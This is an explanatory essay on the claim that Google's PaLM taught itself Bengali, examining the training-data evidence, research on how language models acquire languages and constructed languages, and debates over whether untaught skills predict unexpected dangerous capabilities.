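# Self-taught language in AI systems and the prediction of unexpected dangerous capabilities

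## The claim that an AI taught itself Bengali, and what it is taken to show

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can also translate, answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write software, and their developers did not program or deliberately teach many of these skills. This has contributed to a worry that if a model can learn a language its makers never meant to teach it, a later model might learn hacking, or the knowledge needed for a biological weapon, in the same way, and its makers would find out too late. The best-known version of the story concerns Bengali, the main language of Bangladesh, and reached the public through American television.

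### The broadcast and the objections

On April 16, 2023, the CBS news show *60 Minutes* aired a report on Google's work in AI. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills. His example, as transcribed in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), was a Google program that "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, added that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali", and that "all of a sudden" Google had a research effort aiming at a thousand languages. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then spoke of a "black box", meaning that people in the field have some ideas about why a model gives a particular answer but do not fully understand it.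 When Pelley asked why Google had released a system it didn't fully understand, Pichai replied that he didn't think anyone fully understood the human mind either.

Other outlets repeated the story. Quartz, for one, wrote as plain fact that a Google system had taught itself Bengali.

CBS had not named the program on air. A spokesperson later identified it to the reporters of The Daily Beast's *60 Minutes Made a Shockingly Wrong Claim About Google's AI Chatbot Bard* as PaLM, the Pathways Language Model, which Google had announced the year before. Pichai had in fact already shown off its Bengali, eleven months earlier, at Google's annual conference for developers. In that speech, Pichai (2022) described a prompt with two sample questions in Bengali, each with its answer in both Bengali and English. Google's staff then asked PaLM, in Bengali, for the national song of Bangladesh and for popular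 pizza toppings in New York City, and it answered both correctly in Bengali. The song did not impress him much, because Bengali web pages would surely mention it. The pizza did, because PaLM had probably found that information in English. And PaLM, he told the audience, had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning a sentence next to its translation. (That was wrong, or at least too strong: Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, ran an automated search of PaLM's training text and found 43,046 such pairs.)

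Within days of the broadcast, two well-known researchers objected in public. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team and by then worked at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM, where, according to BuzzFeed News, Google's researchers had listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. PaLM's training data was so large that the Daily Beast put this share at roughly 194 million tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Even at five tokens to a word, that is nearly 39 million words. Mitchell concluded that prompting a model in a language from its training data will quite easily bring out what the model has of that language, and that no AI can speak a well-formed language it has never had access to.

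Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" means and how Google tested it. Her post on the broadcast, *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (2023), attributes much of the surprise to ignorance about the training data. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious "emergent" properties makes it harder to write appropriate regulation and lets companies shift accountability onto the systems they sell. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reported that she called Pichai's remark about the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand" because companies do not turn human minds loose on society.

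In response, Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed to have kept Bengali out of PaLM's training. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali and English. It had not trained the model to translate, answer questions, or carry information from one language to another while answering, he said, and the model had learned these abilities "on its own".

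With Post's statement, Google gave up the claim that made the broadcast remarkable, that the program was "not trained to know" Bengali, since its training text contained tens of millions of Bengali words. Google still made the narrower claim that PaLM had worked out how to connect Bengali and English without being taught to. Mitchell and Google therefore agree that the training text included Bengali, but disagree about whether the result is surprising. The work on a thousand languages was not so sudden. Slator's *Google Translate Updates at Google IO Conference* describes a May 2022 paper in which Google researchers had already built systems for translating across 1,000 languages. Those systems were designed for translation, and their training data included real translations in 112 languages.

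### How a language model is made

Manyika gave CBS a fair account of the basic idea. The next word after "peanut butter and" is usually "jelly", and a language model learns to guess the next word in any text. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. PaLM had 540 billion of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model's guesses are random too.

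Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then computes an error from the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The error is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 if the network gave the token one chance in two and about 4.6 if it gave the token one chance in a hundred. The loss is the average of these errors over a lot of text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error and moves on to more text. Briakou and colleagues report that PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens of online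 conversations, web pages, books, computer code and other writing.

Programmers specify how a language model learns, then test the finished model to find out what it can do. They don't write in rules of grammar or facts about the world. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, gives the example that programmers never enter the statement that apples grow on trees, yet trained models learn it. In that sense every language model is self-taught, and PaLM was as self-taught in English as in Bengali. But "self-taught" can mislead, because people chose the text, the size of the network and the task of prediction.

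A network fresh from pre-training only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore add post-training, which trains the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or with rewards for success at tasks (reinforcement learning). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on people's judgments of the model's answers. Google Research (2023) describes this method as a way to make Bard, the chatbot in the CBS report, give more relevant responses and follow instructions better. Post's remark about completing sentences describes pre-training. A skill that developers reward directly in post-training can't fairly be called untaught, so checking a claim about an untaught skill requires examining both stages.

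A prompt is the text that a user gives a model after training, and it ordinarily doesn't change the model's parameters. Pichai's two sample questions indicated what sort of answer PaLM should give. They could not have taught it Bengali, so any ability it had in Bengali must have come from training.

### The argument from an untaught language to danger

People were already linking self-taught languages to weapons before the CBS broadcast. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the advocacy group the Center for Humane Technology, did so in a talk shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They described a model that had been trained to answer questions only in English but, past a certain size, began to answer them in Persian as well, though they mentioned that its training text included many languages. They then said that ChatGPT had silently taught itself chemistry to a research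 standard, and that people discovered this only after OpenAI had released it to 100 million users. They added that AI researchers had told them there was no way to know what else was in these models. A US senator, Chris Murphy, made a similar claim about ChatGPT and chemistry on Twitter.

Laid out in order, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The system acquired a language that nobody set out to teach it.
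2. A skill that nobody taught shows a general ability to learn.
3. A general learner will also acquire dangerous skills.
4. Those skills will come without warning.

A dangerous skill, or dangerous capability, is one that could enable severe harm, either because people misuse it or because the model uses it on its own. Standard examples are developing cyberattacks and helping to make biological weapons. Lesser failures, such as Bard recommending five nonexistent books to the CBS crew, don't count. A model that has the skill but refuses to use it still counts. Help counts only if it goes beyond what people could manage without the model. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that tested for this kind of help. Some groups planned a biological attack with a language model and others without one, and scorers compared the plans. The models of that time, GPT-4's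 generation, gave no clear advantage.

Each premise can be false even if the one before it is true. The first premise is false, as Google agrees, if it means that PaLM's training text contained no Bengali. Google says it is true if it means that Google never gave PaLM translation as a task. Someone who accepts the first reading on the basis of the second believes something much stranger than what happened.

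The inference to a general ability to learn is harder to judge. In its favor, one training method produced a network that could translate, write code and explain jokes, and Raskin stressed that the same method also works on images and sounds. But any one of these skills may have a narrower explanation, which is that the network learned it from relevant material in the training text. Mitchell's objection is of this kind. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether a model that improves in one field also improves in others where it has had less material to learn from.

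Even if the model is a general learner, it has to learn dangerous skills from something. For hacking, it can learn from the code and writing about code in its training data. For biology the source is less clear, because people who work in laboratories may never have written down some of their hands-on skills. Developers who want a model to program well will also train it to do so deliberately, which takes it some way toward hacking well. That risk doesn't depend on whether a model taught itself Bengali, so the worry about dangerous capabilities could still be right even if CBS got the story wrong.

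### Four meanings of "unexpected"

"Without warning" is the vaguest part of the argument, and the word "emergent", which Pelley and Post both used, does not make it clearer. CSET distinguishes two senses of the word. In the older sense, from the study of complex systems, something is emergent if it is hard to predict from its parts, as an ant colony's behavior is hard to predict from single ants. Everything a neural network can do is emergent in this sense. In the newer sense, emergent abilities are those that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Even this sense combines several ideas that need separate names.

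| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Developers designed no part of the training to produce the skill | PaLM answered questions in Bengali after training to complete text |
| Unforecast | The skill arrived earlier or stronger than stated predictions had it | Forecasters in 2021 expected 52% on competition mathematics in four years; models passed 50% in less than one |
| Abrupt | The measured level goes from near zero to high over a small step in training, model size or time | Scores on three-digit addition jumped once models passed a certain size |
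| Undetected | The model already has the skill, but its testers have not found it | PaLM miscounted the hours in May until the prompt included a worked example |

The mathematics figures come from Harris and Raskin's talk. CSET also reports that forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated the models of 2022, but it adds that their next predictions, for 2023, were much more accurate. The addition example comes from CSET too, and researchers still dispute how much of the jump is due to how the test is scored.

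These properties don't always occur together. An untargeted skill can develop slowly and publicly. Loss falls smoothly as models get larger, and models generally improve at many tasks as it falls, so even an untargeted skill may improve predictably. PaLM's Bengali was already public knowledge by the time of the broadcast, since Pichai had demonstrated it on stage.

A skill can appear abruptly even when the developers planned for it from the start. The same *60 Minutes* report featured AlphaZero, a chess program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learns by playing against itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, told CBS News that it plays at random in the morning, beats him by lunchtime and is stronger than the world champion by evening. DeepMind built AlphaZero to win at such games, and Hassabis could say when it would reach each level. A skill can also improve steadily and still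 be unforecast, if forecasters underestimate how fast it will improve.

Undetected skills are the easiest to mistake for new ones. PaLM went from a wrong answer about the hours in May to a right one, and Pichai stressed that this required no change to its training. When Briakou and colleagues wrote each language's name in that language in the prompt, PaLM's score for translating English into Bengali rose from 27.8 to 43.5, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. With the usual English prompt, about a third of its output had not been in Bengali. Someone who saw only the two scores might think the model had suddenly improved. If Harris and Raskin were right, ChatGPT's chemistry skill was also there at release, and people found it afterwards. CSET warns that tests can generally show that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one.

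A developer therefore gets no warning of a dangerous skill if nobody forecasts it in time and tests miss it once it exists. Abrupt growth makes both failures more likely because it leaves less of a trend to extrapolate and less time between tests. The developer can infer very little about either failure from the fact that nobody aimed for the skill.

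## How a language model picks up a language nobody set out to teach it

GPT-2, a language model OpenAI trained in 2019, picked up some French before PaLM picked up Bengali. OpenAI had tried to remove every non-English page from the training text, but the model could still translate weakly between English and French.

### A little French in an English model

For *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues collected training text from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. After cleaning, this left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Their language filter removed French pages, but plenty of English pages quote French. One news story gave a Canadian election candidate's post in French and then its English version after the words "which translates as".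 In another article, somebody complained about the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum".

The model could learn to translate from these passages without labels marking them as translations. After a French sentence and the words "which translates as", the next tokens are the English version, and a network that can translate will give them a higher probability than one that can't, which lowers its loss. Radford and colleagues generalize this argument. A program built only for translation learns by reducing its error on the translation, given the original. A language model also reduces that error wherever its text contains a translation, because it is trained to predict every token. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. Real training isn't guaranteed to get anywhere near that point. In their early trials, models did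 learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct teaching.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports that GPT-2's training data contained about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. Bengali made up almost the same share of PaLM's training data. To get a translation, the researchers prompted GPT-2 with pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by an English sentence and an equals sign.

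A developer might hope to keep a dangerous skill out of a model by filtering the subject out of the training text. OpenAI's filter worked on whole pages, so it missed French quotations inside English pages, and these were enough for the model to learn a little French.

### Searching PaLM's training text

The evidence for PaLM is much more exact because Briakou and colleagues had access to its training text. They looked for places where English occurred alongside any of 44 other languages. They counted by "instance", meaning a document or part of one, up to 2,048 tokens long.

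The researchers first ran a program that tags each token with its most likely language. They counted an instance as bilingual if it contained at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row in the other language. The English run had to be longer because the program tends to tag too much as English. By this measure, 1.4% of the instances were bilingual.

Text in two languages on the same page may be unrelated, so the researchers read 100 of the English-French instances themselves. In 55 of them they found no translation. For example, a web page carried unrelated text in both languages, or an English author cited a French book by its French title. Twenty contained translations. Another twenty had a looser connection between the two languages, such as an English paraphrase of a French passage or a forum discussion about how to say a phrase in French. The other five were errors,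 mostly in identifying the language.

The last step was to find translated sentences automatically. A second program turned every sentence in a bilingual instance into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning had similar vectors in any language. For each sentence in the less common language, the researchers found the closest sentence in the other language and kept the pair if the two vectors were close enough. They discarded pairs whose lengths differed too much, pairs that were nearly identical, and pairs in which a separate detector judged both sentences to be in the same language. This left more than 30 million pairs, found in 0.34% of all instances, with thousands for each of the 44 languages. The counts for French, which had the most, and for Bengali were as follows.

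| In PaLM's training text | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Instances in that language alone | 109,994,921 | 826,933 |
| Instances that mix it with English | 6,743,637 | 64,012 |
| Instances with at least one translated sentence | 1,929,032 | 16,138 |
| Pairs of translated sentences | 6,618,381 | 43,046 |

To test whether such pairs were good enough to learn from, Briakou and colleagues trained a new translation program on only 3.3 million of the French-English ones. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many of the short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human translation of the same sentence. A program trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection scored 38.1, so the translations in PaLM's text were nearly as useful as those researchers had gathered on purpose.

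Some of the 43,046 Bengali pairs are surely false matches, since the tools may work less well on some languages and the researchers checked only French by hand. But even if half were false, more than 20,000 would remain, although Pichai had said there were none.

The number of translation pairs was also predictable. Across the 44 languages, the number of instances with a translation correlated strongly with the number of instances in that language alone (0.94, where 1 would be perfect). A large enough collection of web text in a language will include translations, so Google could have roughly estimated how many were in PaLM's training text from the amount of Bengali. Google did not set out to teach PaLM to translate Bengali, but a developer who had examined the training text would have had good reason to expect some ability to do so.

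### Training without the translations

Finding translations in the text doesn't prove that PaLM learned from them. Briakou and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see its effect. They used two smaller models of nearly the same design as PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Examples containing translations made up only 0.5% of these models' training text. The researchers trained each model once on the full mixture and once with other bilingual text in place of the translations, so the total amount of text stayed the same.

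With no examples in the prompt, the 1-billion-parameter model's score for translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, the languages with the most text, fell from 12.5 BLEU to 5.1. This means half a percent of the training text had accounted for more than half of the score. With five sample translations in the prompt, the score still fell from 14.8 to 8.9. The 8-billion-parameter model lost much less, going from 24.0 to 22.2 without examples and from 30.4 to 27.4 with five.

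Bengali may behave differently from these languages. The smaller model couldn't translate from Bengali at all, with or without the pairs. The larger one, given five examples, scored 5.8 when trained on the full mixture and 2.8 when trained without the translations. Both scores are so low that the difference may not mean much, but it's possible that a rarer language depends on its few translations until the model is much larger. The full PaLM scored 35.4 on the same test.

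The shrinking effect means that the larger model got most of its ability in the common languages from something other than the translations the search found. Some of this ability may have come from translations that the search missed. It looked for whole sentences, so it would have missed a single word such as "parfum", and its tools made mistakes. The other bilingual text could have helped too, but when Briakou and colleagues removed that as well, the larger model still scored 22.4 without examples. When they trained it only on text that their tagger labeled as English, it still scored 17.3 on the same four languages, though this ability did not extend to languages outside the Latin alphabet.

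### How languages can share what a model has learned

A likely explanation for the rest is that the network represents several languages in partly the same way. A language model turns every token into a vector, and training shapes these vectors. The English word "river" and its Bengali equivalent, for example, both tend to occur near words for boats, bridges and fish. If the network gives them similar vectors, what it has learned from English sentences about rivers also improves its predictions in Bengali, and it doesn't need separate parameters to learn the same thing twice. Strings that are identical in both languages, such as brand names and web addresses in the Latin alphabet, can give this process a starting point.

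Once the vectors roughly line up, the network has much less to learn before it can translate. It can already turn English into vectors that reflect meaning and produce Bengali from such vectors. It still needs to continue in Bengali with the same meaning, and a few translated sentences, in training or in the prompt, may be enough to establish that task. This alignment would also explain how PaLM could answer a Bengali question about pizza toppings with information that probably appeared only in its English training data.

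This fits the ablation well. A larger network predicts each language better and can pick up fainter correspondences between languages. Briakou and colleagues also suggest that larger models make better use of weak signals such as a shared alphabet. A shared alphabet would also explain why the model with only English training text managed French but not languages in other scripts. The ablation is indirect evidence, though, because it measured translation scores and did not examine the vectors inside the models.

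### The same model with a better prompt

Briakou and colleagues found the prompt that raised PaLM's Bengali score so much by looking at how people on the internet introduce the translations in these pairs. Some write "French:", as most researchers do in their prompts, while others write "Français:". Bengali's gain from the second form was typical, as translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points across all 44 languages. These scores, like the Bengali figures, use chrF, which resembles BLEU but compares short sequences of characters, so a word with a slightly wrong ending still gets partial credit.

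Most of the gain came from getting PaLM to write in the right language, which it did 97% of the time with the new label and 69% with the old one. With five sample translations in the prompt, the label stopped mattering, and PaLM scored about 47 on English to Bengali with either label. Translations into English got slightly worse with the new label, so the new label wasn't better in general.

### Learning a language from one book

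Bengali was rare in PaLM's training text, but 826,933 instances is still a lot. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, 2024) tested models on Kalamang, a newly documented language with virtually no presence on the web. As *Cartridges* (2025) describes the test, the model has to translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with their translations. All of this goes into the prompt, so the model's parameters don't change.

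Models did reach a basic competence this way. A person might also study a grammar and then start translating, so this looks like much stronger evidence of a general ability to learn than PaLM's Bengali does. But a grammar book contains both explanations of the rules and example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, different parts of the book and scored its translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares single words and pairs of words.

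| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up more than four-fifths of the book, but on their own they helped less than a plain word list. For translation into English, the examples alone did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but most of that lead disappeared when Aycock and colleagues added glosses, the word-by-word analyses that linguists print under a sentence, to the examples, which then scored 33.7. The researchers also trained a small translation program on the example sentences, and it translated into Kalamang about as well as Gemini did with the whole book.

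They found no evidence that models can effectively use grammatical explanations to translate such a language. Their test had only 100 sentences, most of them short and easy, and the grammar book was written for linguists, so it is hard for anyone to learn from. Gemini did make some use of grammatical information in another task, which was to choose between a correct Kalamang sentence and a version with its words out of order. Adding a compact list of the language's features to the examples improved its accuracy on that task by up to 3 percentage points.

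### Languages that no model can have read

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, set up a stricter test of whether models can learn from explanations. They pointed out that nobody knows exactly which languages were in a model's training data, and that even a very obscure language may resemble one that was. So they made new languages by enciphering French and Latin. Their cipher consistently replaces each letter with another letter or with a consonant and a vowel, which makes the text unrecognizable but keeps the grammar regular. A French plural ending, for instance, becomes a different ending that works the same way. They also reversed the text in some of the languages, which moved word endings to the beginning of the word.

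The test had 1,400 items, each with its own cipher and so, in effect, its own language. Every version of an item's prompt gave the dictionary entries for the words. Some versions added the relevant passage of a grammar book, and others added only the translated examples from that passage. Many of the words to translate didn't occur in the grammar, so the model could get the right form only by working out which rule applied.

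Under these conditions, Marmonier and colleagues found that models learn from explanations to a measurable extent, but less as the grammar gets more complicated. The easiest items were plurals of nouns, and some of the hardest were whole Latin sentences in which the nouns, adjectives and verb all needed the right endings. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on worked solutions that applied French rules step by step. This considerably improved its use of explanations, but the improvement carried over poorly to more complex grammar and to kinds of grammar missing from the training, such as Latin's.

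The two results can be reconciled because Aycock and colleagues measured whole translations, which depend heavily on vocabulary, while Marmonier and colleagues supplied the vocabulary and tested the rules. A model can apply a simple rule it has read, but translated examples were much more useful than explanations for translating Kalamang. Both groups used small models from 2024, and newer ones may learn more from explanations. Still, the experiments give some reason to doubt that a description of a skill is enough for a model to acquire it. This matters for premise 3 because the written record may contain descriptions of some dangerous skills but few worked examples.

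### Esperanto, Klingon and the value of familiar words

People have been inventing languages for over a century, and these languages help separate what a model learns about a new language from what it carries over from old ones. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 constructed languages. Some of these take their words from existing languages. In Interlingua, for example, Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights starts "tote le esseres human" ("all human beings"), which a reader of English or French can more or less guess. Other languages have an entirely made-up vocabulary, such as Kotava, in which the same article starts "kot ayik sokoblir".

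The ten models with publicly available parameters did much better on languages with familiar vocabulary. Translating into English, they averaged 35.2 on chrF++ for these languages and 14.5 for the others. Translating out of English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. Volapük fits this pattern. Its inventor started from existing words but changed them so heavily that they are hard to recognize, and the models scored much lower on it than on similar languages.

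More text in the training data may be another reason for the better scores. To check, Jeong and colleagues took short word sequences from each language and counted how often they occur in the training text of OLMo 2, which is open to search. Among languages with borrowed vocabulary, those whose sequences occurred more often also got better translations (correlations of 0.73 in one translation direction and 0.56 in the other). They found no such connection among languages with invented vocabulary, but the benchmark includes only five of these, too few to rule one out. A small amount of text in a new language seems to help a model more when the model can connect it to a language it has already learned.

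The researchers then fine-tuned one model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately on each of the eight languages for which they had over 20,000 translated sentences. It learned all eight, but at different speeds. Its English to Esperanto score was already 49.5 before this training and rose gradually to 54.3. Its scores for Quenya, one of J. R. R. Tolkien's Elvish languages, and Klingon, from *Star Trek*, stayed low for about the first 16,000 training tokens and then rose steeply, from 8.6 to 68.3 for Quenya and from 7.9 to 56.5 for Klingon.

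This curve needs careful reading, because a flat line followed by a steep one is what people have in mind when they worry about skills that appear without warning. It is based on two languages, and its horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step along it doubles the amount of training. The flat part covers less than 2% of the run and would look like a brief delay at the start on an ordinary axis. Languages whose words are not wholly invented can start slowly too. Lojban's words have sources in natural languages but hardly look like them, and it started at 9.0, about as low as Quenya.

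Translations of the same sentence at different points in training also show the model's progress. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so its speakers have to describe most things in terms of simpler ones. Before training, the model translated "My hovercraft is full of eels" as an ungrammatical sentence containing the English word "eels". After about 65,000 tokens of training, it wrote a sentence about a house with many "eel"s. After about 262,000, it wrote the Toki Pona for "My water-moving house has a rope fish", which is close to the reference translation.

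Jeong and colleagues also looked inside the model for the shared representations that could explain the rest of PaLM's ability. For each language, they took 100 words with their English meanings and recorded the model's vectors for them at every layer. They computed the average similarity between a word and its own meaning, then subtracted the average similarity between a word and the other 99 meanings. This difference would be about zero if the model treated a Klingon word and its English meaning as unrelated. Averaged across the languages and layers, the difference rose during training, so the new words were moving toward their own English meanings in particular.

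This is direct evidence that a model can link a new language to one it has already learned, and that it does so while learning to translate. But Jeong and colleagues trained their model on translations, so their measurement can't show whether the vectors would also move together in a model trained on the two languages only separately. That would have to happen for the explanation of PaLM's remaining ability to be right.

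## Whether skill in one field predicts skill in others

PaLM learned part of its translation skill from translated sentences, and probably learned the rest by representing several languages in partly the same way. If so, it applied what it learned in one language to another. That gives some support to premise 2, that an untaught skill shows a general ability to learn, and to premise 3, that a general learner will also acquire dangerous skills. But English and Bengali are both human languages that describe the same world. Hacking and laboratory biology have less in common with translation, so learning may not transfer to them.

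### The case for a general learner

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued in February 2019 that GPT-2 was a step toward general intelligence. His post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* starts from the idea that modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world. Given a sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs, GPT-2 wrote a battle that included Aragorn and Gandalf, whom the prompt hadn't mentioned. Knowing who else lives in Middle-earth helps to predict text about Middle-earth, so training had given the network some of that knowledge. The knowledge was shaky, and the story was inconsistent about whether there were one or two magic Rings.

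Alexander thought brains learn in much the same way. A brain predicts what it will see and hear next, and it forms concepts because they improve its predictions. Someone who hears chirping and has the concept of a bird can predict that a winged animal is nearby. If a brain can learn about birds by predicting, a network might be able to learn about anything people write about.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disagreed. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, he granted that GPT-2 worked remarkably well in many ways but collected easy problems it got wrong. He thought such systems had no model of the world and had learned only how people string words together.

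Researchers can partly settle this by experiment, and *Against LLM Reductionism* collects several relevant results. Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned a version of PaLM on technical writing. The model then solved about half the problems in a difficult set of competition mathematics. They found no trace in the training text of the 100 problems it did best on, and changing the wording or the numbers didn't make it do worse. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around on a clock. The network learned a method that works for every such sum, using trigonometry to turn addition into rotation around a circle. Li and colleagues trained a network on records of Othello games and found a representation of the board inside it. When they edited this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

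These results are strong evidence against the view that language models only memorize, but weaker evidence for premise 2. Nanda's network is general only in the sense that it learned a rule covering every case of one task, and it can do nothing else. Premise 2 requires a system that is general in a different sense, one that learns many different tasks, including tasks far from its training. A network could have thousands of separate single-task rules, each learned from its own part of the training text, and look like a broad learner in tests limited to subjects in that text.

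The GPT-2 researchers' argument that perfect prediction requires translation also applies to every other skill that people show in writing. The essayist Gwern Branwen, as quoted in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, called this reasoning "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him. He was more impressed by GPT-3, the much larger model that followed GPT-2 in 2020. His *Scaling Hypothesis* points to its "unpredicted meta-learning", its ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. This ability is better evidence of a broad learner than any single skill, though the examples may often just indicate which already learned task the user wants, as Pichai's two sample questions did for PaLM.

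### The argument from human evolution

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted transfer on a much larger scale. He expected some team to eventually build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He cited humans as a precedent because they landed on the moon without having been naturally selected for rocket engineering.

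Soares thinks this happens because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Arithmetic works in a similar way, since someone who has learned to add apples can also add coins. A system that has learned enough of these common lessons could apply them in fields where it has had no training. He expects the change to be fast, and calls it a "sharp left turn". On measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, he notes, life on Earth improved slowly until humans built machines that far outdid every other animal. (Most of his post concerns a further claim, that a system's good behavior would not carry over to new fields along with its skills. Premise 3 doesn't depend on that.)

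Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), replies that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals pass on their genes, but almost everything they learn dies with them. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates genes once. Culture then let humans pass on some of their learning through speech and teaching. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On his account, brains had been improving smoothly, and the jump came when learning began to accumulate across generations.

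AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run, in which the network keeps what it learns from one step to the next and builds on it. Each new leading model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last one, so reusing the old model's learning would not produce a jump like the human one. Researchers have tried training procedures with an inner learner that starts afresh each time, as an animal does. Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner learner, and a follow-up that performed about as well with almost all of that computation removed.

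Pope argues that people can do so many things because earlier generations kept adding to what there was to learn from, partly through science. He concludes that human history gives no reason to expect a sudden gain in generality unless the training data expands to match.

Soares had heard the objection about culture before and chose not to argue it at length. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defended the comparison with evolution in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, and Pope replied by restating the main disagreement. Soares uses evolution as evidence for general facts about optimization that would produce the same jump in AI, while Pope thinks the jump came from causes particular to evolution.

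Pope's reply is convincing about the speed of the human jump, because he identifies a specific cause and shows that ordinary training lacks it. It leaves open whether different tasks teach common lessons. If they do, skills will carry over between fields in AI systems, whatever happened in human evolution. The moon landing is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Evolution didn't select the engineers for rocketry, but they had studied it for years, could draw on centuries of recorded physics, and had many rockets explode before they succeeded. Humans are general learners who became good at rocketry through material and practice, and an AI might need both too.

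### How much translation should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to weigh the inference from translation to general learning. Suppose there are two explanations for a model that can translate. The broad one is that training produced a learner that can handle many fields, including some with little material in its training text. The narrow one is that the model learned to translate from the bilingual text it saw and can't learn much beyond its material. The rule is

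odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if broad ÷ probability of the evidence if narrow).

A broad learner trained on a large sample of the web would very probably be able to translate, say with probability 0.95. A narrow learner probably would too, say with probability 0.90, because the web is full of translations. (Both figures are invented for the example.) The ratio, 0.95 ÷ 0.90, is about 1.06, so someone who thought the broad explanation 30% likely before seeing the translations should raise that to 31%.

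A failure would have been more informative. The chance of failing is 0.05 for a broad learner and 0.10 for a narrow one, so a failure would have halved the odds that the system was a broad learner, lowering the probability from 30% to about 18%.

Testing more languages does little to distinguish the two explanations. PaLM translated 44 languages to some degree, but if the narrow explanation is right, the same web text accounts for all of them, so after the first few successes the others are almost certain under either explanation. Raising 0.95 ÷ 0.90 to the 44th power gives a ratio of about 11, which would be strong evidence, but this calculation is valid only if each language is a separate test.

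A result is strong evidence for the broad explanation only if a narrow learner would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose a model masters a field after its developers have checked that the training text contained almost nothing about it. If this has a probability of 0.5 under the broad explanation and 0.05 under the narrow one, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a 30% belief in the broad explanation rises to 81%. The experiments on smaller versions of PaLM produced weaker evidence of this kind. The 8-billion-parameter model kept most of its score in common languages after researchers removed the translations they had found in the training text, which is more likely if the model can connect languages without direct examples. But the training text still contained a great deal of material in each of those languages.

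### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that even a long list of skills can mislead, because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. AlphaZero learned to beat Demis Hassabis at chess in a morning, but it played millions of games in that time. By Chollet's definition, a person who reached the same level after a few thousand games would be the more intelligent learner.

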